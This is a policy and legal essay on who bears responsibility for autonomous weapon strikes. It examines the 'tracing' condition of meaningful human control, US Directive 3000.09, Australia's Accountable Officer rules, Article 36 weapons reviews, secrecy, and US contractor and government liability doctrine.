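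Philosophers have a reason to trace responsibility to such people anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Frances Kamm's discussion of a dilemma in which a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will be. Kamm traces the responsibility to the captain because he created the choice. Officials who field a munition that gives its operator four seconds to abort an attack have likewise created the operator's choice. But the captain knows exactly what he is doing to Jim, so the officials' case resembles his only if they knew that four seconds was too short or took the risk that it might be.

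*Meaningful Human Control* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2023) proposes that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. The approving officials have great authority, since any one of them can stop the munition by refusing to sign, but they have little ability to examine its software. Under the proposal, they have a duty to correct this mismatch, either by learning more or by refusing to approve what nobody can explain to them.

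### "Traceable" in the Pentagon's sense

The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which the defense secretary adopted in February 2020 and Directive 3000.09 repeats, include one called "Traceable". It requires that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation. It also calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

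This resembles the tracing condition but lacks half of it. A company could satisfy the principle with well-informed engineers and excellent records even if every engineer believed that someone else was responsible for the consequences. Under a separate principle, "Responsible", personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. But the department can apply the two principles to different people, and the second does not require anyone to be aware of their responsibility.

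Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case with knowledgeable programmers and overconfident commanders. The commanders are surely "relevant personnel", and one can argue that their understanding is not appropriate, so the Pentagon's principle is not met. But "appropriate" is vague enough to allow the reply that a commander needs only a general idea of the weapon. On that reading, the department could meet its principle even though nobody satisfies the tracing condition, because the programmers understand the weapon but the commanders are responsible for it.

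The Pentagon's principle is better in one respect, because it requires documents that an auditor can check and the tracing condition does not.

### Australia's named officers

Australia's approach spreads control over a weapon's whole life instead of concentrating it in two high-level approvals. Its government described this "System of Control" to the UN expert group in 2019. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) quotes Australia as saying that the system "incrementally builds upon itself" by embedding controls in design, development, training and use.

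Lauren Sanders, a former Australian Army legal officer, uses the example of a rifle to explain the idea in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (2024). A soldier's shot follows many earlier acts of control. A government decided to buy the rifle, testers checked that it worked, lawyers confirmed that it could meet legal standards, instructors trained the soldier, and commanders set rules for opening fire. The System of Control has nine such stages, from the government's strategic priorities to an evaluation after the action. On this view, a weapon could lawfully strike without human intervention after deployment, because people had already set the limits on what it could do.

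Sanders thinks the approach is useful but sees a danger in spreading responsibility over so many stages. Unless the government states clearly who is responsible for what, everyone may assume that legal compliance is "someone else's problem". Officials can also adopt the approach without changing anything, because it largely describes what a modern military already does.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) partly addresses this worry. At every stage of an AI system's life, an identifiable "Accountable Officer" must answer for its current state. This officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and communicate them to the next Accountable Officer before handing over responsibility. Officials must also record the transfer. Officers remain accountable for their decisions and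 contributions after they move on, and for any tasks they delegate.

Under the Australian policy, the officer who brings the munition in the dust example into service would have to write down that it mistakes buses for troop carriers and accept that risk in their own name. An officer who left this out of the handover would have broken a specific rule, and an investigator could prove it by comparing the test report with the transfer record. The American directive requires senior officials to verify that training exists, but it does not require one named person to accept a list of limitations and pass it to another. The Australian policy therefore comes closer to the tracing condition, because it requires the person who answers for the system to know its limits too.

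The policy only partly ensures that one person has all the understanding that tracing requires. Someone can accept a list of two hundred risks without understanding the one that matters. The policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who manage equipment and do not choose targets, so the last recorded handover may take place well before the battle.

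According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, commanders at that point must take responsibility for AI target recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed" and cannot fully audit, sometimes within ninety seconds. In the article's view, the March 2026 policy sets out principles but does not yet define the standard that such a commander has to meet. The article is about software that advises people. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon may have more time to think beforehand, but also relies on other people's knowledge and has no recommendation to reject after launch.

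### One person, or several between them?

Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) describes an older version of this difficulty in government, the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejects both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. Thompson holds that an official is responsible if their act or omission contributed to the outcome and they did not act under compulsion or in excusable ignorance. On this account, the tester who wrote a vague summary and the lawyer who reduced it to an average can both be responsible for what they did, however many other people were involved.

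In *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart are more worried about cases in which a group can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome although none of its members can. Suppose that the tester's summary was a little vague, the lawyer's opinion a little general and the training course a little short, and that together these lapses caused a busload of deaths. Each lapse is too small to make the person who committed it responsible for those deaths.

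Sharing an understanding is different from dividing it, though the two are easily confused. If a tester, an official and a commander sit in the same briefing, and all three learn about the dust and expect to answer for the result, then all three satisfy the tracing condition for the munition. Nobody objects to that, but there is a dispute about cases in which one person knows about the dust and a different person expects to answer for the strike.

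Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are ambiguous about whether one person must have all the understanding. They require a weapon's actions to be traceable to the understanding of "one or more relevant human persons", which suggests that a group could share it. But they then specify "at least one human agent" who meets both requirements, and their example of the programmers and commanders confirms that it isn't enough for different people to meet one requirement each. When they discuss design, they again describe different people along the chain who can do their own tasks and are aware of their responsibility.

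The best argument for requiring one person to have all this understanding is that it could prevent harm. On the morning of a dusty launch, the programmer who knows about the buses does not call the commander, because target decisions are her business. She would cancel the launch if she knew, but has no reason to ask. The launch goes ahead even though people in the organisation have all the knowledge and concern needed to stop it. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini make a related demand, that humans must keep the roles of "accountability attractor", "fail-safe actor" and "moral agency enactor". A person who is meant to be both accountable and a fail-safe needs to know when the weapon is likely to fail.

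The argument for dividing the understanding among several people is that nobody can check everything. In Jeroen van den Hoven's example, an airline pilot may have the cockpit "inspected by others" before the flight. In a split-second emergency, the pilot normally defers to the automatic collision-avoidance system but may override it, for instance when the other aircraft's pilot is obviously overriding theirs. If commanders are like pilots, they can leave the inspection of a munition to testers and lawyers.

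How far this supports dividing the understanding depends on what the inspectors tell the pilot. If they explain when the collision system will take over and how to override it, the pilot understands the system and answers for the flight, so one person meets both requirements even though others did the inspection. If they just sign a logbook to confirm that the aircraft is fit to fly, the pilot knows only that competent people have checked it.

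Pilots are right to rely on such signatures because airliners mostly fly in conditions that engineers have tested thoroughly. A commander may have to use a munition in conditions its testers never tried, so a signature is not enough. The commander also needs to know which conditions were tested. Van den Hoven's example shows that other people can do the inspecting, but it is much weaker evidence that they can also do the understanding.

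Pilots can be let down by the rules for using a system even when the system itself works. In July 2002, an airliner and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The airliner's collision-avoidance system had issued an instruction to climb, but the crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. German investigators found that the crew had failed to follow the system's instruction, but also that the rules and manuals on using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. Even a crew that had read every manual could have been unsure which instruction took priority. Responsibility for that confusion traces to the organisations that wrote the rules.

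In *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness*, Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio (2020) give another reason to think that control can belong to several people. They rank the reasons behind a machine's behaviour by how close each is to the action. A driver's intention to turn right is close, while the plan to get home safely is more distant. A system can respond to the reasons of several people at once, and even to those of a company or a state. A munition might respond to an operator's intention to hit a convoy, a commander's plan to block a road and a government's policy of sparing civilians.

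This is a good account of how control can be shared, but it concerns tracking, which is about whose reasons the machine follows. Tracing is about who understands the machine. Several people's reasons can guide a weapon even if none of those people understands it. For example, a government can have a firm policy of sparing civilians while nobody who works for it knows how the munition responds to a bus in dusty conditions.

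A position between the two sides seems most workable. No single person has to know everything about the munition, but someone has to know the limits that matter for the decision at hand, know which questions nobody has answered, and expect to be held responsible for going ahead. That person can get all of this information from others. This standard is much easier to meet than mastery of the software, but the dusty launch still fails it, because no one involved had both the warning and the responsibility.

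### Can a legal reviewer be the person to whom a strike traces?

It is unclear whether legal reviewers can satisfy the tracing condition. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state it, the condition requires somebody "involved in designing, programming, operating and deploying" the system, and a lawyer who reads a file and writes an opinion does not obviously do any of these.

The pilot example suggests a broader view, since responsibility for a crash can trace to a careless aircraft inspector, who doesn't design or fly aircraft either. A lawyer who can stop a munition by refusing to approve it, or set conditions on where commanders may send it, has at least as much influence on its use as an inspector has on a flight.

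Reviewers would meet the condition more easily if they joined the work earlier. An article in the ILA Reporter argues that the legal review of an autonomous weapon should run throughout design and procurement, so that it informs the weapon's development as well as assessing whether its use would be legal. A lawyer who told engineers to make the munition abort when dust obscures its target would have helped to design it. But the same lawyer would later have to judge a feature they had requested, and might be slow to find fault with it.

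Even a reviewer with real influence may not get to choose the acceptable error rate, which Sanders regards as a policy decision. If a minister or a general has accepted one wrong target in a hundred, that person is a better candidate for responsibility than the lawyer who applies the figure, provided they knew what it would mean on a road full of buses.

The other obstacle is that reviewers may expect to answer only for their legal opinion. The Strategist's *Modernising defence must respect international humanitarian law* reports widespread criticism that Article 36 reviews lack accountability. Even so, a reviewer can be to blame for a careless review. But responsibility for a strike traces to the reviewer only if they knew the munition's relevant limits, had the power to stop or restrict it, and understood that the families of the dead could reasonably ask why the reviewer had allowed it.

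## How often are these reviews and tests carried out, and who can read the results?

A strike can be traced to a reviewer or tester only if someone reviewed or tested the weapon. Most states bound by Article 36 probably have no procedure for reviewing weapons. The United States has several procedures but discloses little about how often officials use them.

### Twenty states with a procedure

The most careful count is in Jevglevskaja's book *International Law and Weapons Review*, which cites works up to 2021. Based on three kinds of evidence, it found at least twenty states that had a review process or had officially confirmed having one.

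| Evidence | States |
|---|---|
| Confirmation to the ICRC by 2006 | Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Interviews with the reviewing authorities | Austria, Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland |
| Statements in connection with UN weapons talks | Argentina, Denmark, Finland, Israel, Italy, Mexico, Russia |

Statements at the talks are the weakest evidence, because a government can say that it complies with Article 36 without showing anyone a review. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, which leaves 18 of the 174 states that were parties at the time, or about 10%. A state that has a procedure may not use it for every new weapon, and nobody seems to have counted the states that review weapons regularly.

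Buchan wrote in 2026 that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, but that number comes from a 2019 article. All these counts could be too low, since Article 36 does not require states to announce their reviews. Jevglevskaja nevertheless thinks it reasonable to assume that most states have no review mechanism. Jevglevskaja adds that delegates at the UN talks mention reviews so often that a lay participant could easily conclude that most of the governments there conduct them.

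The share of weapons that somebody has reviewed is probably higher than 10%, because the twenty states include many of the largest arms exporters. But some importers may be relying on the exporter's review, which the ICRC says they cannot do. The list is also missing some states where relevant weapons are made, such as Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol and is home to the maker of the Kargu-2 drone. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that some analysts think the Kargu-2 attacked retreating forces in Libya without an operator's involvement, though the manufacturer disputes this.

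The number of states that conduct reviews may not grow much. Jevglevskaja lists India among the states sceptical of Article 36 reviews in general, and China and Brazil among those that doubt their usefulness for autonomous weapons.

Outsiders can read about the procedures of perhaps a dozen states. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes those of the United States, New Zealand and seven European countries, based on governments' answers to a questionnaire. Denmark published its regulation in 2018, and Australia has a guide for its military lawyers. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) reported that several states had supported exchanging their procedures at the UN talks.

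Results are much harder to obtain, and no state appears to publish them routinely. Sweden probably comes closest, since members of the public can request its decisions unless they are classified. A bereaved family can use a published procedure to work out which office should have reviewed a weapon, but not whether that office did so or what it found.

### The American senior review

In March 2019, more than six years after the Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*). The armed services may not have proposed a weapon that needed it, since the exemptions cover most of the defensive systems then in use. The statement therefore does not show that officials ignored the rules.

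The armed services can also avoid the review by restricting how they use a weapon. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. Used like that, the Altius counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The restriction is a safeguard while it lasts, and the directive would require a senior review before a service dropped it. But that review would happen only if somebody recognised that the change in operating procedure made the drone an autonomous weapon.

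After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon stopped answering the question it had answered in 2019. Its spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and gave no reason. In August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy said, "We have started that process", and added that the details were classified. This could mean that officials were reviewing a weapon, or only that they had set up the new procedure. In June 2026, DefenseScoop still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about its use of the directive.

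The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in March, does not give the number of approvals or waivers. It reports that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons, and stresses that US policy does not prohibit them. Just Security interprets the directive as meaning that the military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but acknowledges that the Pentagon has never said so directly. The public evidence therefore does not show whether the Pentagon has granted any approvals since 2019.

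Congress has given itself a better view through three successive defence acts:

- The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons for it.
- It must send the committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.
- It must notify them of any waiver within 30 days.

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, contains the text of the waiver rule. Each notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the Pentagon expects the waiver to last. This partly makes up for the lack of an expiry date in the directive. The waiver rule also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by replacing the current one. The same section adds legal reviews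 to the yearly report.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has sent Congress any of these yearly reports or waiver notices. None seems to be public.

### Fewer testers and faster fielding

No treaty requires governments to report their weapons tests, so there is no international count of tests to compare with the count of states that conduct legal reviews. In the United States, the best public evidence on how weapons perform is the unclassified version of the yearly report to Congress by the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office oversees the armed services' operational tests.

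In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior executive. That cut its staff by about half, from 94, *MIT Technology Review* reported that June. Hegseth justified the cut in his memorandum by saying that redundant functions slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon's budget request the following year would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

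The armed services carry out most of the testing themselves, so halving this office's staff does not halve the number of trials. But the services want the weapons, and the office's job is to question their results. With half the staff, it must examine fewer programmes or examine each one less closely. If it misses a weakness in a munition's test plan, the three officials who conduct the senior review are less likely to hear about it.

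Hegseth's AI memorandum of January 2026 increased the pressure for speed. It encouraged the Pentagon to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took what the association calls unprecedented coercive actions against it.

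The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The government has good reason for this rule, since troops can't rely on a weapon that its maker can switch off during a battle. But the rule also means that a developer who discovers a dangerous fault in a fielded system can only warn the government, not stop the system alone. Once the warning arrives, responsibility for continuing to use the system lies mainly with officials.

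In the memorandum, Trump called for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also required testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI systems. He gave officials 120 days to propose standard test methods and to set up a curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations, and asked for plans for a national-security AI test range. If agencies carry out these instructions well, more people could understand the systems they use.

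The memorandum is weaker on who is responsible for mistakes. Under the heading "Accountability", commanders, directors and agency heads remain responsible for meeting obligations on civil liberties, privacy and free speech, but a wrongful strike abroad does not obviously fall under any of these. A Pentagon official was more explicit in a statement to NOTUS that month, placing responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool with "the human operator and the chain of command". The statement does not mention the people who test or approve a weapon. The official also said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop", which is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

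### The argument over speed

In making the government's case, Trump wrote in the memorandum that America's rivals were developing autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" while American bureaucracy held back adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that AI can protect troops and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. On this view, delay also leads to deaths, because until a munition's new software is approved, troops must either fight without the munition or use the old version, which may confuse buses with troop carriers.

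Experience in Ukraine supports the concern about delay. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out that militaries there adapt software and drones within days. Retraining a program on recent battlefield data can improve it, but the necessary tests may take longer than developing the next version. In that case, a review that begins only when the weapon is ready is out of date by the time it ends, and any fault it finds also affects the versions developers have built in the meantime.

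Senator Gallego (2026) worries most about friendly fire and harm to civilians. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, he warned that one such incident could lead an ally to restrict or revoke American use of its bases or airspace. An adversary would then have a motive to cause incidents by manipulating systems the Pentagon had fielded hastily. He asked six questions, including whether the department had assessed this danger and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. When NOTUS interviewed him about a week later, he had received no reply.

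Former officials differ on how worrying a revision would be. Michael Horowitz, who studied automation bias and led the Pentagon office responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He thought the 2023 version could already accommodate new technology, and suggested that Congress could put the role of human judgement into law. Armed forces have a strong interest in weapons that hit the right target, since their own troops are often nearby, but less interest in finding out how a weapon responds to a civilian bus far from those troops.

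The effect of a faster process depends on which part the Pentagon shortens. If a finished test report spends three weeks on an official's desk, removing that delay loses no information. But the official would know less about the weapon if testers saved time by skipping the trials in dust. Wood and Hamilton similarly accept that some bureaucratic reform is necessary, but argue that it cannot remove the basic difficulty of testing systems that learn. They also argue that many seemingly pointless rules exist because of past accidents, some of them deadly.

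### A directive due in September

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, but no revised text had become public by December 5. On September 23, Wood and Hamilton still described the senior review under the directive as part of the current process. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on December 2, describes plans for a new headquarters to unite the military's drone efforts by October 2027 but does not mention a new directive. The revision may be late, or the Pentagon may have completed it without publishing it. If it has, the defence committees should know, because the law requires the Pentagon to notify them.

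Hegseth has also been changing approvals for particular kinds of weapon. In November he issued a corrected version of guidance meant to reform the lengthy process of buying and fielding weapons that destroy drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Some of these weapons probably qualify for the exemption for defending bases and vehicles, so they would get only the ordinary approvals.

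The 2023 directive is public, although the approvals themselves are secret. Anyone can read which three officials must approve a weapon before fielding and what they must verify. After a wrongful strike, a journalist or a senator can therefore try to trace responsibility by asking a named under secretary whether they saw the test results. If the new version were secret, outsiders would not know whom to ask.

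Trump also ordered the Pentagon to review the directive every year, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews should help the rules keep up with the technology. They could also make investigations harder, because the rules may change several times between a munition's approval and its use. If officials approve a munition in 2027 and troops launch it in 2031, investigators would need the version of the directive that applied at approval.

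### What secrecy does to tracing

People can meet the tracing condition even when the results are secret. An under secretary can read a classified report on buses in blowing dust, understand it, and expect to answer for approving the munition anyway. But a court, an inquiry or a victim's family that later wants to confirm that the under secretary did so cannot see the report.

The case for classifying the reports is strong, because an enemy could use them. If an enemy learned that nobody had tested the munition in smoke, they would lay smoke. If they learned about the buses, they could try to steer the munition towards one and then publicise the deaths, much as Gallego fears. Test reports can also contain companies' trade secrets and reveal how well American sensors work. Unfortunately, what the weapon gets wrong, and in which conditions, is both what an enemy would most like to know and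 what matters most for tracing responsibility.

That argument does not cover everything the Pentagon withholds. An enemy would learn very little about how to defeat these weapons from the number that have passed the senior review, and the Pentagon disclosed that number in 2019, when it was zero. Confirming that a particular weapon is under review could expose a secret programme, but publishing a yearly total would reveal much less. In a memorandum reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), Pentagon officials themselves blame outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission.

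Secrecy can also harm the people who use the weapon. Instructors who lack the clearance to read the results of the dust tests can teach only the average failure rate. If the operator then destroys a bus, her best defence is that somebody knew about the danger and did not tell her, but she may not be allowed to see the file that proves it. Secrecy also helps protect the officials who left the warning out of her course, since few people can compare the course with the test report.

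For an American autonomous weapon, access to the main documents is roughly as follows.

| Document | Who can read it outside the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| The 2023 directive | Anyone |
| Legal review | Mostly nobody, though the yearly report to Congress must now cover legal reviews |
| Senior review | Congress's defence committees, through the same report |
| Waiver | The defence committees, through a notice that may have a classified annex |
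| Operational test results | Congress, with a public summary for some programmes |

Closed review by legislators is the most developed remedy. Its main advantage is that a committee that learns of an approval or waiver before troops use the weapon can still question the decision. The waiver notice must be unclassified apart from any annex, but the law does not require anyone to publish it or require the Pentagon to state who understood the weapon's limits. A notice could give "urgent need" as the reason and describe the munition accurately without mentioning the effect of dust. A committee member would have to ask separately whether the deputy secretary knew about the buses before granting the waiver.

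The Pentagon's inspector general and the GAO, Congress's audit office, can look further into a particular case by examining classified files, and can publish their conclusions without the sensitive details. For example, an inspector could confirm that the under secretary received the dust results two weeks before signing, without revealing the failure rate. The family would have to trust the inspector, but they would no longer depend entirely on the word of the official who approved the weapon. An inspector can confirm this only if the file records what the official received and when, which a signature under a list of seven verified points doesn't show.

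## Does approval expose developers and reviewers to legal liability or protect them from it?

An approval can have legal effects even if no one outside the Pentagon may read it. If a munition wrongly destroys a bus, the passengers' families might sue the developer or the government, and prosecutors might consider charges. Liability means being legally punishable or bound to pay. It is narrower than accountability, which can also include answering to a parliament, an employer or a professional body. In American civil law, approval reduces liability more often than it creates it. It can protect the developer, and other rules protect the officials who gave it.

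### The contractor defence

In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the award.

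When the case reached the Supreme Court as *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a majority of five that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications
2. the equipment conformed to them
3. the supplier warned the United States about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

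The first two conditions ensure that a government officer, and not just the company, considered the feature in dispute. Scalia added the third because a manufacturer that feared losing the contract could otherwise keep quiet about risks without penalty.

Suppose the developer of the munition in the dust example knows that it mistakes buses for troop carriers. If the developer tells the Pentagon and officials approve the design anyway, the developer has a good defence and the officials know about the defect. This gives developers a reason to disclose what they know, which helps in tracing responsibility. But the developer only has to send the warning, and it gets the same protection whether the official studies the warning or files it unread.

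The third condition also covers only dangers that the supplier knows about, so a developer that never tried the munition in dust has nothing to disclose. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the defence would apply to the most blatant defect "so long as the contractor missed it", and that the government's approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an officer without the expertise to notice the defect. The rule therefore removes the incentive to hide a known fault, but developers may still benefit from not looking for faults. The Pentagon's own tests reduce that incentive if they include dusty conditions.

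Boyle's father had proposed a stricter rule, which another appeals court already used. It would protect a company that took a substantial part in the design only if the company warned of the risks in good time and pointed out the alternatives it reasonably knew of, and the government clearly told it to go ahead anyway. Scalia thought this might be a reasonable rule for ordinary accidents but would discourage companies from contributing to designs. The rejected rule looks better for tracing responsibility because it would give companies a reason to record that an official had seen both the danger and a safer option.

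### Did anyone approve what the software learned?

Unlike a drawing, which shows an officer which way a hatch opens, a specification cannot show anyone how a trained program will respond to a bus.

Scalia gave two examples in which a government order does not give the manufacturer special protection. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer remains liable for leaving out a safety feature, because it could have included the feature and still met the contract. If an officer orders a stock helicopter by model number, the government has no significant interest in how the hatch opens.

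A contract for target-recognition software probably resembles the one for the air conditioner. It might require the program to find 90% of tanks and mistake no more than 2% of civilian lorries for tanks, without specifying how. The developer would then struggle to show that officials had approved whatever makes the program confuse buses with troop carriers. The developer could reply that officials had approved the error rate, and that any accepted error rate includes some victims. Courts do not seem to have decided such a case. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused the defence in a dispute about cleaning up polluted sites for the Army Corps of Engineers because the specifications were not reasonably precise.

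Software updates raise a similar problem. If developers retrain the program after approval, the version that attacked the bus may not conform to what officials approved. A developer that wants to keep its protection therefore has a reason to seek new approval, which the developer of a fast-changing weapon might otherwise prefer to avoid.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) makes the content of an approval even more important. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a military contractor, Fluor, set off a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise him. When Winston Hencely, an injured soldier, sued, lower courts dismissed the case because the contractor was involved in combat activities under military command. In April the Supreme Court disagreed,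 holding by six votes to three that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what the lawsuit challenges.

Although *Hencely* is about supervising an employee rather than designing a weapon, a developer's lawyers can conclude from it that general approval of a munition may not be enough to protect the developer, and that they should get officials to accept each known weakness in writing. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that defence contractors were expected to reconsider their risks and prices after the decision. If contractors also demand more specific approvals, officials will find it harder to sign without understanding what they are accepting.

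### What protects the officials

An under secretary who approves a munition faces little risk from a civil suit. When someone sues a federal employee for negligence at work, a 1988 law generally makes the United States the defendant instead. The United States has agreed to be sued for its employees' negligence, with exceptions, three of which cover most of what could go wrong with a weapon.

The first is the *Feres* rule, which the Supreme Court created in 1950. It prevents service members from suing the government for injuries "incident to" their service, so soldiers whom the munition hits by mistake cannot sue the Pentagon for approving it. In November 2025 the Court declined to reconsider the rule in a case about an airman who was killed while riding his motorcycle home for lunch, when a government employee distracted by her phone turned her van in front of him. Justice Sonia Sotomayor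 (2025), in *Beck v. United States*, agreed that *Feres* was hard to justify but thought Congress, not the Court, should change it.

The discretionary-function exception protects officials' policy judgements. It applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused", according to the statute as quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Accepting one wrong target in a hundred looks like a policy judgement, so the exception would probably protect even a bad decision.

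Approval does not protect an official who skips a mandatory step. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine claimed that officials had licensed the vaccine without the safety data that their own rules required. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because officials have no discretion to break a specific rule. By the same reasoning, approving a munition without the required legal review is riskier for the government than approving it after a poor review. A procedure with precise requirements therefore creates more liability than one that requires officials to confirm that testing was "adequate".

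The third exception matters most for a strike on a bus, because it covers any claim arising from combatant activities in time of war. A federal appeals court applied it in a case about the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The victims' families sued the United States for negligence and the makers of Aegis, the ship's combat system, for defective design. Judge Stephen Reinhardt (1992) ruled against them on both claims in *Koohi v. United States*.

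Reinhardt gave three reasons for protecting the government. The threat of lawsuits makes people cautious, and Congress did not want caution in battle. War has so many innocent victims that it makes little sense to single out a few for compensation. And few Americans would want to punish service members for acts of self-defence. The protection therefore applied whether or not the crew had been negligent.

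Reinhardt's first reason does not fit the companies, because engineers who design a combat system in peacetime are not making life-or-death decisions under fire, and everyone wants them to be cautious. Reinhardt instead protected the companies on the ground that neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs authorised force, even if it attacks them by mistake.

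The dismissal also meant that no judge or jury decided what had gone wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *GE Sued Over Vincennes Radar* (1989) reported the relatives' allegation that the radar had identified the airliner as an attacking F-14 fighter. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overruled it. Responsibility traces to the designers if the relatives are right, but to the crew if Kahn and colleagues are.

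*Hencely* may have reduced the suppliers' protection. The Supreme Court said that the interest in shielding combat decisions can block a suit against a contractor only if the challenged action was, in substance, the military's own. It is hard to call a weakness the military's decision if officials never knew about it. The majority did not discuss *Koohi*, and neither does Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), although it names two other circuits whose tests no longer stand. A court could still hold that the developer owed the bus passengers no duty of care.

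The prospects of a lawsuit thus depend heavily on who was hurt.

| Person harmed | Can they sue the United States? | Can they sue the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| American soldier hit by mistake | No, because of *Feres* | Possibly, unless the developer meets the three *Boyle* conditions |
| Foreign civilian killed in a wartime strike | No, because the strike is a combatant activity | Not under *Koohi*, though *Hencely* may have changed this |
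| American civilian hurt in a peacetime test | Possibly, unless the mistake was a policy judgement | Possibly, unless the developer meets the three *Boyle* conditions |

Peter Asaro, a philosopher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, points out that the military could sue a supplier over a bad product, but a wrongly targeted victim has "no real legal recourse".

A suit against a developer could also reveal what officials knew. Justice Samuel Alito warned in his *Hencely* dissent that Fluor would try to blame the military, demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath. He saw this as a serious intrusion on the government's power to wage war. Such demands and questioning are also among the few ways an outsider might learn whether an under secretary had read the dust results, though the government could try to withhold the documents as state secrets.

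### Why criminal courts rarely reach the people behind a weapon

Immunity from civil suits does not prevent criminal prosecution, but prosecutors have to prove more. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* explains that an unlawful attack is a crime only if the person responsible launched it with some form of intent or knowledge. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a person must usually mean to cause a result or know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted such knowledge as virtual certainty. A developer who knows that the munition sometimes confuses buses with troop carriers is not virtually certain that it will attack any particular bus.

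This is less straightforward when troops use the munition many times, because an official who knows the failure rate can be virtually certain that some launch will go wrong. If the munition attacks the wrong thing in 1% of launches, and troops launch 2,000, the chance that every launch goes right is 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion, assuming the launches are independent. But a court would probably want proof that the official knew about a particular attack. Armies have always known that some shells will land in the wrong place, and nobody treats buying artillery as a war crime.

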